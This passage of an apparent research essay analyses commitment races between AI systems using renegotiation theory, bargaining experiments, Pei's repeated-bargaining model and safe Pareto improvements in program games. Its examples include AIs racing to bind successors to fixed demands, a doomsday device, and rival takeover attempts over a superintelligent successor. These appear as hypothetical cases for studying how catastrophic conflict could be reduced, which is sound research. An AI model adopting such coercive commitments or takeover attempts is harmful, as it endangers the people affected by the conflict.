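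Now suppose the worse project can use only 200. Insisting on that project when the loan could be 225 would cost the lender money too, so both parties would agree to drop the punishment. With four rounds left, the lender therefore has no threat beyond the penalty, and the loan falls back to 100. Over six rounds, the loans are 225, 150, 100, 225, 150 and 100. Both parties can foresee each drop, but neither can prevent it because they would later cancel any threat that could.

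### What this means for bargaining lock-in

Suppose A and B divide a new pie of 10 slices in every round. Each names a demand, and if the demands exceed 10, neither gets anything. If both demand the whole pie, neither can gain by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. Doing this in every round is weakly renegotiation-proof for the same reason that permanent mutual defection is. Strong renegotiation-proofness excludes it, since both would prefer, for example, 5 slices each.

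This seems to be what the reply needs, but it follows from an assumption about the negotiators. Farrell and Maskin suppose that the players are "competent negotiators" who have no trouble reaching a credible agreement that no other credible agreement improves on for both players. They wanted to know which agreements last if negotiation always succeeds, so their theory can't be evidence that it will succeed. The same is true of Dutta's model of repeated attempts at commitment.

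The theory also doesn't settle who gets what. In the pie game, any two demands that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, and repeating them in every round is strongly renegotiation-proof. A might arrive with a plan that gives A 6 slices per round, and B with a plan that gives B 6. Each plan is renegotiation-proof, but if each agent follows its own, they get nothing. Renegotiation-proofness is a property of a plan that the players share, so it doesn't determine whose plan they should adopt.

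Allowing players to pay each other doesn't help with this. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, study players who can fine each other for cheating. If the players are patient and have enough wealth, strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria always exist and waste almost nothing. But every efficient division that gives both players more than a hostile opponent could hold them to is then strongly renegotiation-proof, provided the players are patient enough. Fines make it easier to enforce a deal, but A and B would still disagree about which deal to enforce. (Pei uses a limiting version of renegotiation-proofness in a model of repeated bargaining that does favour some divisions over others.)

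The chance to renegotiate undermines an agent's refusal of greedy demands, as it does with Gerratana and Koçkesen's delegate. Agents who want to discourage greed and still be free to renegotiate need punishments that reward the victim. In the pie game, for example, an agent that had demanded too much could accept a small share for a few rounds while the other took a large one. The victim would then have no reason to cancel the punishment. This requires later rounds and an offender with reason to care about them, so it offers no protection in a single high-stakes encounter.

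Agents may also see that being free to renegotiate leaves them worse off. In Ray's example, each player gets 7 if they talk only once and 6 if they can talk again, so before the game starts, both would prefer to give up the second conversation. Capable agents who could bind themselves might therefore agree to make their punishments irreversible. This would be lock-in without a race, since both want the commitment. If A then cheated by mistake, or if B wrongly believed that A had cheated, they would be stuck with Z and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

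Players in Farrell and Maskin's theory make non-binding plans and can change them after every round. The theory includes no irreversible commitments, so it doesn't cover an AI that has built a successor with a fixed demand and can't call it back. It doesn't show that agents will avoid lock-in, because it only describes agents that have already avoided it.

Farrell and Maskin also assume complete information, so their players know each other's payoffs and recognize any deal that would benefit both. Private information can prevent such deals, as it can in Dewatripont's model of contracts. The analysis also covers only two players. The theorems extend to larger groups, but Farrell and Maskin doubt that the concepts still make sense there, because some players could renegotiate among themselves and leave out the rest. A commitment race among many AIs would raise this problem.

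### Does the original agreement keep its force?

Economists also disagree about when players would renegotiate. Farrell and Maskin assume that once both players prefer a new plan, the old one no longer matters. They discuss several other economists who assumed otherwise.

In David Pearce's model, players may keep a punishment that hurts both of them. They abandon it only for a plan whose worst continuation would still be better for them than what they face now, so they have no good reason to switch if every alternative needs equally harsh threats. Pearce found that the loss from renegotiation disappears as players become very patient.

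Peter DeMarzo treated the original plan as a social norm that either player can insist on returning to at any time. A new plan therefore works only if both players keep preferring it to the original at every later point. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a hostile opponent could hold them to, so renegotiation rules out almost nothing.

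Geir Asheim used a similar norm to explain why players might refuse to renegotiate even when both seem to gain. Suppose A has cheated, and the norm prescribes a punishment that hurts both players. They could agree to resume cooperating instead, but B could pretend to agree, cheat A, and then insist on restoring the norm. B would go unpunished because both players had departed from the prescribed punishment, and the norm doesn't punish simultaneous departures. This could leave A worse off than under the original punishment, so A refuses to renegotiate.

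We don't yet know which assumption fits AI systems, and the answer depends on their design. An AI that treats its first bargaining policy as a norm it may always return to could keep threatening and carrying out punishments that hurt both sides, while one that cares only about the future would abandon them. Both could be equally good at reasoning, so an AI's capability doesn't tell us which kind it is.

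### Experiments with people

Economists have run lab experiments to test whether threats become less effective when people can talk again later. Before those tests, Davis and Holt (1999), in *Equilibrium cooperation in two-stage games*, found that subjects sometimes used a second stage to reward cooperation and punish cheating, and that cooperation rose sharply when they did.

Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, used a two-stage game in which the threat of punishment in the second stage can support cooperation in the first. Some subjects could exchange messages only before the game, and others could also do so between the stages. Messages before the game increased cooperation when no later messages were allowed, but had a significantly smaller effect when subjects knew they could talk again. An early version of the study, in Andersson's thesis, reports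 less first-stage cooperation when subjects could talk between the stages. The theory predicts this if people discount threats that they expect to be able to renegotiate.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found the opposite. They had 346 students play a two-period game in which each player chose a low, medium or high price. In the first period, each player earned 60 points if both chose high, but if one chose medium and the other high, the one who chose medium earned 114 and the other lost 24. In the second period, each player earned 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium, and 30 if both chose low. In all three cases, neither player could gain by changing only their own price.

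Two players who colluded throughout earned 180 each. A cheater earned at most 144 if the victim responded with the low price, but 234 if the cheater persuaded the victim to go back to the high price. As in Ray's example, the only threat strong enough to protect collusion was one both players would want to cancel. If they could always renegotiate, there should have been no collusion in the first period.

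Each student played 20 rounds of this two-period game, with a new random partner each time. The first ten were silent, and by the tenth, 86% chose the low price in the first period. For the last ten rounds, the students fell into five groups:

- One group still couldn't communicate, and its members moved even closer to everyone choosing the low price.
- Two groups could send only fixed types of message before the game. Collusion rose at first and then collapsed, even when the messages could include a plan for punishing cheaters.
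- One group could chat freely before the game. Collusion fell and then recovered, and 72% chose the high price in the final round.
- The last group could chat before the game and again between the periods. It colluded the most, and its collusion never declined.

The students did renegotiate. After one player cheated on an agreement to choose the high price, someone proposed returning to that price in 89% of the conversations between periods. Punishment became weaker, and explicit threats almost vanished.

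| | Chat before the game only | Chat between periods too |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations before the game with an explicit threat of the low price | 14% | 2% |
| Victims who still chose the high price after being cheated | 45% | 65% |
| The same, in the last five rounds | 39% | 75% |

Cheating therefore earned a lot of points for players who could chat between periods, an average of 35 extra in the fifth and sixth rounds with chat, but most of them still didn't cheat.

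Cooper and Kühn think this happened because victims could tell cheaters off. When only their partner had cheated, 73% of subjects did so, often harshly. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas". Rebuking a cheater doesn't lower the victim's payoff, so the victim has no reason to bargain the rebuke away. In this respect, it resembles the punishments that survive renegotiation in Farrell and Maskin's theory.

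The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In this group, 56 of the 76 students never received a rebuke, and they cheated on only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on 49%, and on 52% after a rebuke, so rebukes didn't reform them. Cooper and Kühn infer that the honest majority feared a rebuke, partly because these students were so quick to rebuke others, but they call this an educated guess. Comparing the two groups can't confirm it, since students who rarely cheat rarely give anyone a reason to rebuke them.

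The two experiments disagree about whether a chance to renegotiate reduces cooperation. The kind of communication may explain the difference, since Andersson and Wengström limited what subjects could say, while Cooper and Kühn let them write anything. In a follow-up with the same game but only fixed messages, Cooper and Kühn found that a chance to renegotiate didn't change the level of collusion. This suggests that free conversation matters, though the follow-up didn't reproduce the fall in cooperation that Andersson and Wengström found. Cooper and Kühn also doubt that rebukes would have as much effect between companies, where people may feel less bound by a promise to a rival, and it's possible that AIs wouldn't mind rebukes at all.

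In Cooper and Kühn's data, 36% of pairs failed to return to the high price after one player had cheated and somebody had proposed going back. They failed although they knew all the payoffs, could talk freely, and would both have earned the most possible by agreeing. They also didn't have to settle how to divide anything, as agents with incompatible demands would. Some victims presumably preferred revenge to money, which an AI might not. But the students' failures show that understanding the game and being able to talk don't guarantee the successful renegotiation that the theory assumes.

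## Repeated bargaining in which each deal becomes the precedent for the next

Farrell and Maskin's players can renegotiate but can't bind themselves. Ellingsen and Miettinen allow binding commitments, but their players bargain only once. Pei combines commitment and renegotiation in a game where two players bargain repeatedly, can give up some payoff to commit in every period, and don't stay in arrangements that waste much of what they could share. If the players are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, the game has equilibria in which both ask for half almost every time. This supports the expectation that capable agents will avoid conflict, although these players don't avoid it by staying flexible.

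### How a period works

In each period, A and B divide a new pie. Without seeing the other's choice, each either stays flexible or pays a small cost *c* to commit to a share between half and everything. If both stay flexible, they divide the pie according to the precedent, which is the last division they successfully made.

| What they choose | This period's division | Next period's precedent |
|---|---|---|
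| Both stay flexible | Follows the precedent | Unchanged |
| One commits, the other stays flexible | The committed player gets its demand, the other gets the rest | This division |
| Both commit to half | Half each | Half each |
| Both commit, and the demands exceed the pie | Neither gets anything | Unchanged |

Pei restricts players to strategies that depend only on the current precedent, so they can't punish someone for past greed except insofar as it changed the precedent.

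Pei's benchmark is a game in which the players can't influence the precedent. Their actions then don't affect later periods, so each period is a one-shot game. By the dominance argument for such games, neither player would commit to less than the whole pie. Their combined payoff would be at most 1 per period, where 1 is the value of a whole pie to one player. If each values half a pie at 0.7, as in the earlier example, an even split would give them a total of 1.4.

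When the players do determine the precedent, Pei proves that some equilibria give them a total payoff arbitrarily close to that maximum, provided they are patient enough and the payoff they give up to commit is small enough. This holds for any initial precedent that gives both players something.

With the cost of committing still at 0.03 and a discount factor *δ* of 0.99, Pei's equations imply that under an equal precedent each player demands half 97.7% of the time, stays flexible 2.3% of the time, and demands everything about once in 2,200 periods. The players clash in fewer than one period in a thousand, and each averages a payoff of 0.67. In the one-shot game with the same numbers, they clashed 81% of the time and averaged 0.07.

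Lowering the cost of commitment to 0.01 reduces the average to 0.02 in the one-shot game but raises it to 0.69 in this equilibrium. So even if AIs can bind themselves at almost no cost, conflict need not become more likely between agents who expect to keep dealing with each other.

### Why players pay to ask for half

Committing to half is pointless in the one-shot game, but in Pei's game it protects the precedent of an equal split. If A demands everything and B demands half, both lose this period's pie, but that precedent still holds in the next period. If B had been flexible, A would have taken the whole pie and set a precedent for taking everything.

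The players can't demand half every time, though. If A always did, B could save 0.03 by staying flexible and still get half. But if B were always flexible, A would demand everything. So each player has to randomise, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its three options.

B can demand half or stay flexible. Staying flexible saves B 0.03, but if A demands everything in that period, B loses its share of all later pies, which totals about 66 in the example. A 1-in-2,200 chance of that loss reduces B's expected payoff by 0.03, which cancels the saving.

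A's choice between demanding half and demanding everything depends on how often B is flexible. If B has demanded half, A loses 0.7 by demanding everything. If B is flexible, A gains about 30 by doing so, nearly all of it from later periods. The expected loss and gain are equal when B is flexible 2.3% of the time.

The argument against moderate demands in the one-shot game also rules out anything in between, such as 70%.

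B's refusal to give way resembles proportional refusal, but ordinary self-interest is enough to justify it, without an unusual decision theory. Yudkowsky's responder gives up money it could have had when it refuses $4, whereas B loses 0.03 by refusing a deal that gives it nothing, and so protects a future worth much more.

### Punishment without waste

Once B has given in to a demand for everything, A demands everything in nearly every period and B accepts. A continues to pay for its commitment because B would take the pie and set a precedent in its own favor if A were flexible too often. From then on, B's expected payoff is zero, while A's is about 0.97 per period.

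This outcome is terrible for B but wastes almost nothing. As with the one-sided punishments in Farrell and Maskin's theory, the player who benefits has no reason to cancel it. But here the player who gave in suffers, rather than the one who was greedy. A player whose greedy demand fails loses only that period's payoff.

Pei rejects an easier way to discourage greed, in which the players expect a lopsided precedent to start a fight where both often demand everything. In the example, they would clash in about 94% of periods, so winning the precedent would be worth almost nothing. Earlier models of legislatures, where last year's division is this year's default, relied on wasteful punishments to reach efficient outcomes, but players who could renegotiate would cancel those punishments.

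To exclude such threats, Pei requires equilibria to be asymptotically renegotiation-proof. As the players become very patient and the cost of commitment becomes very small, both this period's expected payoffs and the players' long-run average payoffs must come arbitrarily close to what they could get by dividing a pie without waste. This must hold for every possible precedent, including those the players never reach.

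Both parts of this condition matter. If A and B took turns getting the whole pie, they would waste nothing in any period but would average only about 0.5 each, whereas splitting every pie evenly would give them 0.7 each. Conversely, very patient players could destroy a whole pie today with almost no effect on their long-run averages.

Neither Pei's version nor Farrell and Maskin's strong version is stronger than the other. Farrell and Maskin compare an equilibrium only with other renegotiation-proof equilibria, whereas Pei compares it with every division of the pie. But their version must hold exactly at a given discount factor, while Pei's allows losses that vanish in the limit. In the example, each player still loses about 0.03 per period compared with a free even split.

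### Fair commitments are still commitments

In Pei's model, players prefer to commit nearly all the time, whereas the reply to the commitment-race problem assumes that capable agents prefer to keep their positions open. More patient players stay flexible less often because they lose more from a single concession. If A proved to B that it would stay flexible, A would lose the later pies as well as this one.

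Pei's result therefore supports the reply's conclusion but not its reasoning. Conflict is rare because the players commit to compatible demands, which they can do only if they agree about what is fair. In Pei's model, an even split is the obvious standard because the players are identical and the pie has no disputed features. If one AI used the Nash formula to divide each pie and the other used the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula, each could commit to what it considered fair and they could clash in every period.

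Pei also lets the players renegotiate only at the start of a period, before either has committed. Once they have committed, they either can't back down or would lose too much by doing so, which means that incompatible commitments always destroy that period's pie. The model therefore doesn't support the hope that agents could make incompatible commitments first and resolve them later.

### Other equilibria of the same game

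Pei proves that good equilibria exist but doesn't show that players will find them. The equations for an equal precedent have two solutions, and Pei uses the one with little conflict. In the other solution, with the same costs and patience, each player demands everything about 96% of the time. They destroy the pie in more than 99% of periods and receive an average payoff of 0.0003 each, which is far worse than in the one-shot game.

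The players keep fighting because a precedent is so valuable. Each has only about a 1-in-3,200 chance of finding the other flexible, but success would be worth about 97, so the expected gain makes up for the 0.03 a player loses by trying. Repetition increases both what a player loses by conceding and what the other player gains.

Suppose A expects the equilibrium with little conflict and B expects the one with constant conflict. They would clash about 93% of the time, until a period in which A happened to be flexible and B took everything. This would happen after about 46 periods on average. Each player would be following a strategy from a different equilibrium of the game.

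Pei's renegotiation condition rules out the constant fight, but only because Pei assumes, as Farrell and Maskin do, that the players will coordinate on something better. It doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which one player gets everything. Suppose that, even under an equal precedent, A always demands the whole pie and B always gives way. B can't gain by resisting, because A would make the same demand next time. Almost nothing is wasted, so this equilibrium satisfies the condition. Pei's theorem concerns even splits because they maximise the total payoff, not because renegotiation leads to them.

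The effect of a precedent also depends on what the players expect. In Pei's construction for players who start with an even split, a precedent of 60 to 40 would lead the favoured player to demand everything and the other to yield. In the construction for players who start at 60 to 40, the same precedent gives both players nearly the payoff of an even split. So two agents could agree about every past deal but disagree about what those deals entitle them to.

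Other models of repeated bargaining have the same difficulty. In 2007, Abreu and Pearce studied players who interact repeatedly and can offer each other enforceable contracts. So many divisions of the surplus are possible in equilibrium that the theory doesn't predict which one will occur. Abreu and Pearce obtained a prediction by adding a small chance that each player mechanically follows some fixed strategy, such as never accepting less than a certain amount.

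People may find the even split more easily than the theory suggests, as Chlaß and Miettinen's subjects did. But those subjects had no precedents to defend and no long series of future pies at stake.

Pei's 2025 paper has drawn little published discussion so far, and RePEc, a database of economics research, lists no works that cite it. Pei's CV from March (Pei, 2026) no longer lists the original title but includes a working paper called *Commitment and Agreement in Repeated Bargaining*, which is probably a revision.

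### When one commitment settles everything

The theorem concerns very patient players, but the benefits of precedent can appear much sooner. We can read *δ* as the chance that another round will follow. With the same payoffs as before, Pei's equations give these results for an equal precedent:

| Chance of another round | Rounds on average | Each demands half | Each stays flexible | Each demands everything | Average payoff per round |
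|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 10 | 81% | 19% | 0.5% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 2 | 44% | 51% | 5% | 0.64 |
| None | 1 | Never | 10% | 90% | 0.07 |

Even players who expect only two rounds on average can do nearly as well as those who expect a hundred. But if the chance of another round is below about 16%, the equations have no solution in which players demand half. The players must also be unsure when the series will end. If both know that a round is the last, its deal can't affect any later one, so neither has a reason to commit to half.

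These rounds all have equal stakes. If the first deal were worth far more than all later deals combined, protecting the precedent would hardly matter, and the players would be close to playing the one-shot game.

A commitment in Pei's game lasts for one period, so a player who loses a pie in a clash can choose again in the next. An AI that builds a successor with a fixed demand might instead commit itself for every period. If A could bind itself to demand everything for ever, and B knew this, B could do no better than to always give way.

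If both players can commit permanently before the first round, they are playing Ellingsen and Miettinen's game with the whole series of pies at stake. Suppose a permanent commitment costs 3% of what the whole series is worth to a player who gets all of it, and players who don't commit permanently average 0.67 per round in Pei's good equilibrium. By the earlier formula, each player commits permanently about 91% of the time. They then clash about 83% of the time, and lose every pie instead of one. Future dealings therefore protect the players only if their commitments expire well before the relationship ends.

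An agent that meets a counterpart only once may still have other negotiations to protect. Schelling described a union that bargains with many employers and a management that deals with no other unions. The union can credibly refuse a concession because conceding would weaken its position with other employers, but the management can't use the same argument. Precedent therefore favours the side with more future business, which may not be the side with the fairer demand. Precedent also matters only if outsiders learn both what the union first demanded and what it finally accepted. If two AIs are dividing nearly everything that either will ever bargain over, neither has other negotiations to protect.

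## Programs that renegotiate after making incompatible demands

Two AIs that bargain only once have no precedent to protect. But if they can read each other's code, each can keep its demand and still arrange for a less harmful outcome than the usual conflict when their demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses this idea to give the most developed formal version of the reply. It aims to reduce the harm from clashes rather than their frequency. The agents don't have to lower their demands or agree on what is fair.

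### Programs that read each other

In a program game, two players simultaneously submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program takes the other player's program as input and picks an action, so it acts as a conditional commitment.

In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program that implements a mutual promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

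Conditional commitments help less with bargaining. DiGiovanni and his co-authors imagine two AI assistants that have to agree on a time for a meeting. The first assistant's employer gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second's gets the reverse. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing. Each assistant could submit a stubborn program, which always picks its employer's favourite slot, or a careful program, which does the same unless the other program is stubborn, in which case it accepts the other slot. If each assistant thinks the other has probably submitted the careful program, each does best by submitting the stubborn one, and the meeting doesn't happen.

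Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium. Each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong. DiGiovanni and his co-authors asked what agents would still agree to do when they can be wrong about each other.

### What a renegotiation program does

DiGiovanni gives an example in his 2026 research agenda. A and B are negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor, and each will try to take over if they can't agree. A's original program demands a 50% share whatever happens. B's original program demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B sets off the device.

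Now suppose each adds a renegotiation clause to its original program. A's new program works as follows:

1. It reads B's program and checks whether that also has a renegotiation clause. If not, it runs A's original program.
2. If B's program has a clause, A's program works out what would happen if the two original programs met. In this case, B would set off the device.
3. It looks up which fallback each clause proposes in place of that outcome. A fallback has to be at least as good for both sides as the outcome it replaces. Here, both clauses propose that A and B each attempt a takeover without any doomsday device.
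4. If the two fallbacks are the same, it carries out A's part.
5. If they differ, it does what A's original program would have done, and B sets off the device.

B's program follows the same steps. A still demands 50%, B still demands 80%, and B would still use the device against an opponent without a clause. A and B still fight over the successor, and the clauses only prevent the worst version of that fight.

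Adding such clauses is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022. They considered people who send delegates to play a game for them and can't put probabilities on what the delegates will do. Two countries that would otherwise fight over territory might tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each country as likely to win as it would be in the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

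### Why an agent would add the clause

If both sides add matching clauses, neither can end up worse off, but each has to decide without knowing what the other will do. The paper shows that, given its own beliefs, each player expects to do at least as well with a clause as without one.

Suppose A is making this decision. If B's program has no clause, or its clause proposes a different fallback, A's program runs its original version and nothing changes. If the fallbacks match, A gets at least as much as it would have from the original programs. A doesn't need to know how likely each case is, because it does no worse in any of them.

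This argument assumes that B won't punish A for including a renegotiation clause. A must be certain that, when the programs don't renegotiate, B's program will treat A's new program exactly as it would have treated the original. DiGiovanni and his co-authors find punishment implausible because the clause doesn't change how A's program treats a program that doesn't renegotiate with it. They also assume that an agent that is indifferent between including the clause and leaving it out will include it.

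A renegotiation clause avoids the main weakness of a revocable demand, which is that a firm opponent can exploit it. But the clause does not protect against an opponent without one.

### Choosing among fallbacks

If A's clause had proposed a coin toss for control of the successor and B's had proposed two takeover attempts, B would have set off the device. There are usually many fallbacks, some better for A and some better for B, so A and B face the original bargaining problem again when they disagree over which one to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem (SPI is short for safe Pareto improvement).

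Suppose A and B are dividing 10 slices. The efficient splits run from (10, 0) to (0, 10), with A's payoff first, and each gets −20 if they conflict. If A accepts only (10, 0) as a fallback and B accepts only (0, 10), their fallbacks don't match and both get −20.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors let each program offer a set of fallbacks instead. Each program might accept any improvement on conflict that gives the other agent no more than 0. The best outcome the two sets share is then (0, 0). The agents could reach it by throwing the pie away, or by a lottery with an 80% chance of an even split and a 20% chance of conflict.

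A gives up very little by offering this set. If B also accepts (10, 0), A gets all 10 slices. With a single fallback, A would have to choose between its favourite outcome and one that B is more likely to accept.

Offering more than this could leave A worse off. Suppose B would have accepted (10, 0), but A's set also includes (3, 3). B can then remove (10, 0) from its own set and get 3 instead of 0, which reduces A's payoff from 10 to 3. If A adds (0, 0) instead, B has no such incentive, because it gets 0 from either outcome.

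Even adding (0, 0) could hurt A if A did so regardless of what B's program accepts. B might accept both (0, 0) and (4, −2), and the rule for choosing between shared fallbacks might pick (0, 0), so A would get 0 instead of 4. The programs therefore let each agent's set of acceptable fallbacks depend on the other's. A adds only fallbacks that are at least as good for both sides as the outcome they would otherwise have reached.

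The two programs also need the same rule for choosing among the fallbacks they share. DiGiovanni and his co-authors argue that this isn't another bargaining problem, because an agent that dislikes the rule can get the same result as under another rule by changing its set of fallbacks. The agents only have to settle on some rule, much as they have to settle on a programming language.

### The guaranteed floor

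The paper's main theorem uses the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome as that player's floor. DiGiovanni and his co-authors call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum, following Matthew Rabin. Under the theorem's assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well if it accepts fallbacks down to its floor, and if both do so, neither ends up below its floor.

In the example, A's worst efficient outcome is (0, 10) and B's is (10, 0), so the floor is (0, 0). Each agent is guaranteed at least what it would get by conceding everything.

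The value of this guarantee depends on how bad conflict would have been:

| Conflict gives each | The floor gives each | Loss from a clash, compared with an even split, without the floor | The same loss with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| −5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The floor removes most of the damage when conflict is far worse than surrender. The theorem therefore helps in Chicken, where the driver who swerves gets 2 and a crash gives both drivers 0. It adds nothing in games like the one with firm and revocable demands, where agents who clash lose only what they were dividing, because two agents who get nothing are already at the floor.

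The theorem also relies on an assumption about how agents behave when they are indifferent. A similar argument would show that A loses nothing by adding only its favourite outcome, (10, 0), to its set. If A and B each added only their own favourite, their sets might have no outcome in common. DiGiovanni and his co-authors make the seemingly reasonable assumption that an agent accepts more fallbacks whenever it loses nothing by doing so.

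Yudkowsky's stepwise concession procedure also guarantees the floor if everyone uses it. The new contribution here is an argument that each agent would choose to take part.

### Whether renegotiation can guarantee more

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that renegotiation guarantees nothing above the floor, even if the programs renegotiate many times and every round must make both players better off. Suppose A expects B to concede a little more in each round and to offer A almost everything by the last one. A's best plan is to concede very little per round and wait. If B expects the same of A, both concede very little and finish barely above (0, 0). For any amount above the floor, however small, there are beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions and leave both players with no more than that amount.

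The shorter version that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) published under the same title no longer makes this claim. It refers readers to the online supplement for full proofs, and nothing in it contradicts the earlier result. The omission changes the paper's stated claims more than it changes what we should expect from renegotiation. In both versions, the proven guarantee covers only the floor.

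That doesn't mean agents will usually end up there, since two agents with more generous sets can do much better. For example, if A accepts anything that gives B up to 6 slices and B accepts anything that gives A up to 5, they can reach an efficient split. But the theorem gives no reason to expect agents to be this generous, and agents that disagree about fairness may not be.

### When a safety net raises demands

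A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone if they keep their original strategies. But agents may demand more when they have a safety net, as Friendly might once Clippy had joined the concession procedure.

We can see how much this matters by returning to the game in which each agent chooses between a firm demand for 9 slices and a revocable demand. Two revocable demands still lead to an even split, but a clash between firm demands now gives each agent −20. The equation for *p*, the probability that each agent is firm, becomes:

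9(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, so *p* = 4/25.

Now suppose both add clauses that replace conflict with (0, 0), which brings back the payoffs of the earlier game.

| | Each agent is firm | They clash | Each averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clauses | 16% | 2.6% | 4.36 |
| Clauses, with demands unchanged | 16% | 2.6% | 4.87 |
| Clauses, with demands adjusted | 80% | 64% | 1.80 |

If the agents bargain as they did before, the clauses add about half a slice to each agent's average. If they expect the clauses when they choose their demands, they clash 25 times as often, and each loses more than half of what it would have averaged without the clauses. Neither falls below the floor, so this is compatible with the theorem. The theorem only compares the programs available to one agent, given its beliefs about the other, so it doesn't rule out that both agents do worse when everyone expects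 renegotiation than when nobody has thought of it.

Neither agent can do better by removing its own clause. If B's program is firm 80% of the time whatever A does, A still averages at most 1.8 slices, and being firm becomes disastrous.

Agents might therefore take part only with counterparts whose demands don't rise as a result. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition:

- Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part.
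- Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% from everyone, whether or not they take part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known its counterpart wouldn't take part. Likewise, the programs of the bold agents in the last row of the table make the same demands of every opponent, but those demands are higher because the agents expected a safety net.

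When agents choose their programs independently, renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence automatically. DiGiovanni finds it less clear exactly why agents should also require foreknowledge independence, although some researchers consider it important. One benefit he mentions is that an agent whose demands haven't risen is no more likely to end up in conflict with opponents who refuse to renegotiate. Another possible reason, based on the table, is that without foreknowledge independence, even two agents who both renegotiate can end up worse off.

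Foreknowledge independence is hard to check because a program's code shows what it would demand from other programs, but not what its designer would have written without expecting it to renegotiate.

### A flaw in the argument for the floor

The theorem also requires A to be certain that B's program won't accept less when A adds the floor to its own set of fallbacks, though B's program may accept more. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the paper, argued that B has no reason to accept less, because A has added no outcome that is better for B and worse for A than the one they would otherwise have reached.

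The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a problem with Algorithm 2, the paper's program for renegotiating with sets. It offers the floor to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that opponent renegotiates, so the opponent has less to lose by being aggressive.

Suppose B's program can either accept an even split, which A would agree to, or hold out for all 10 slices. If B holds out and A doesn't give in, B gets −20 without A's offer and 0 with it. Without the offer, holding out is worthwhile only if B thinks A will give in more than 83% of the time. With the offer, that threshold falls to 50%. So A may lose an even split by trying to protect both sides from the worst outcome.

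In an April 2026 update for readers of the summary, DiGiovanni accepted that the original argument is questionable and wrote that Algorithm 2 should be reworked because its unconditional offer invites exploitation. The proposed fix is to make the offer conditional, so that A would accept the floor only if B's program is no more demanding than it would have been without A's offer. If B held out because of the offer, B would lose it and face −20 again.

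The repair looks sensible, but nobody has yet published a proof that it works. The update describes it as promising, but without much confidence. DiGiovanni's agenda says it appears straightforward but still needs formal confirmation. The theorem remains valid if its assumptions hold, but there is now less reason to think that real agents would satisfy them. This matters a great deal because those assumptions rule out the aggressive responses that the reply needs to explain away.

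Finnveden and James Faville also questioned whether agents can expect to avoid punishment for having a clause at all. B may not want to base its demand on the details of A's program, because an agent that adapts to details is open to manipulation. It might consider only whether A is the kind of agent that renegotiates. If B thinks such agents tend to give in, it could leave out its own clause and demand 90% from them instead of 80%. A would then be worse off for having a clause, even though the two programs never renegotiated.

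### What the agents have to know about each other

The repair requires A to check what B's program would have done if A's had been different. In a program game this is easy in principle, because A's program can read B's code and work out how it would respond to other inputs. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is idealised. Their players read each other's code exactly, can recognise a renegotiation program by its form, and have already agreed to submit programs. They suggest that countries could approximate this setting in climate negotiations by passing laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws.

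Such checks may be much harder for two large AI systems. Even if A showed B its code, B might not be able to tell how A would have bargained in a different situation. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might avoid some of this difficulty. Suppose B might threaten to destroy something A values. A builds a successor that also dislikes some harmless event, such as B painting a certain rock blue, and that gives in to threats to paint the rock exactly as often as to equally credible threats of destruction. If B would slightly rather paint the rock than destroy A's property, B will threaten to paint the rock. B extracts as much as before, but if the successor refuses, B paints the rock and leaves A's property intact.

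B might then need to verify only that A has changed its successor's goals and handed the bargaining over to it. DiGiovanni lists this possible advantage as a question for research. Surrogate goals may also have to come before any other bargaining commitments, so an AI that commits early could rule them out.

The theorem also assumes that the agents choose their programs independently. Each must either believe that its own choice is negligible evidence about the other's or ignore such evidence when deciding. This assumption excludes much of what Kokotajlo worried about, especially acausal bargaining. The theorem also leaves out the race itself, because neither agent can gain by committing first if both programs arrive at the same moment.

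DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work, the core argument doesn't seem to require agents to choose their programs simultaneously, but he wants to check this more carefully. An agent that moves first could announce its program to influence what the other submits. More speculatively, advanced AIs might respond to a counterpart's program and also to the beliefs or decision theory that led the counterpart to choose it.

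### Promises that others can check afterwards

Some agents can't show each other how they make decisions, but can still make promises that an observer could check by watching what they do. A court could enforce these promises, or the agents could keep them to protect their reputations. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that need only such promises.

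The main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the part in the other's territory, but it always does better by claiming only the disputed part, so by default neither claims the whole. If both claimed the whole and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1, a larger total than they can get from any combination of claims to only the disputed part.

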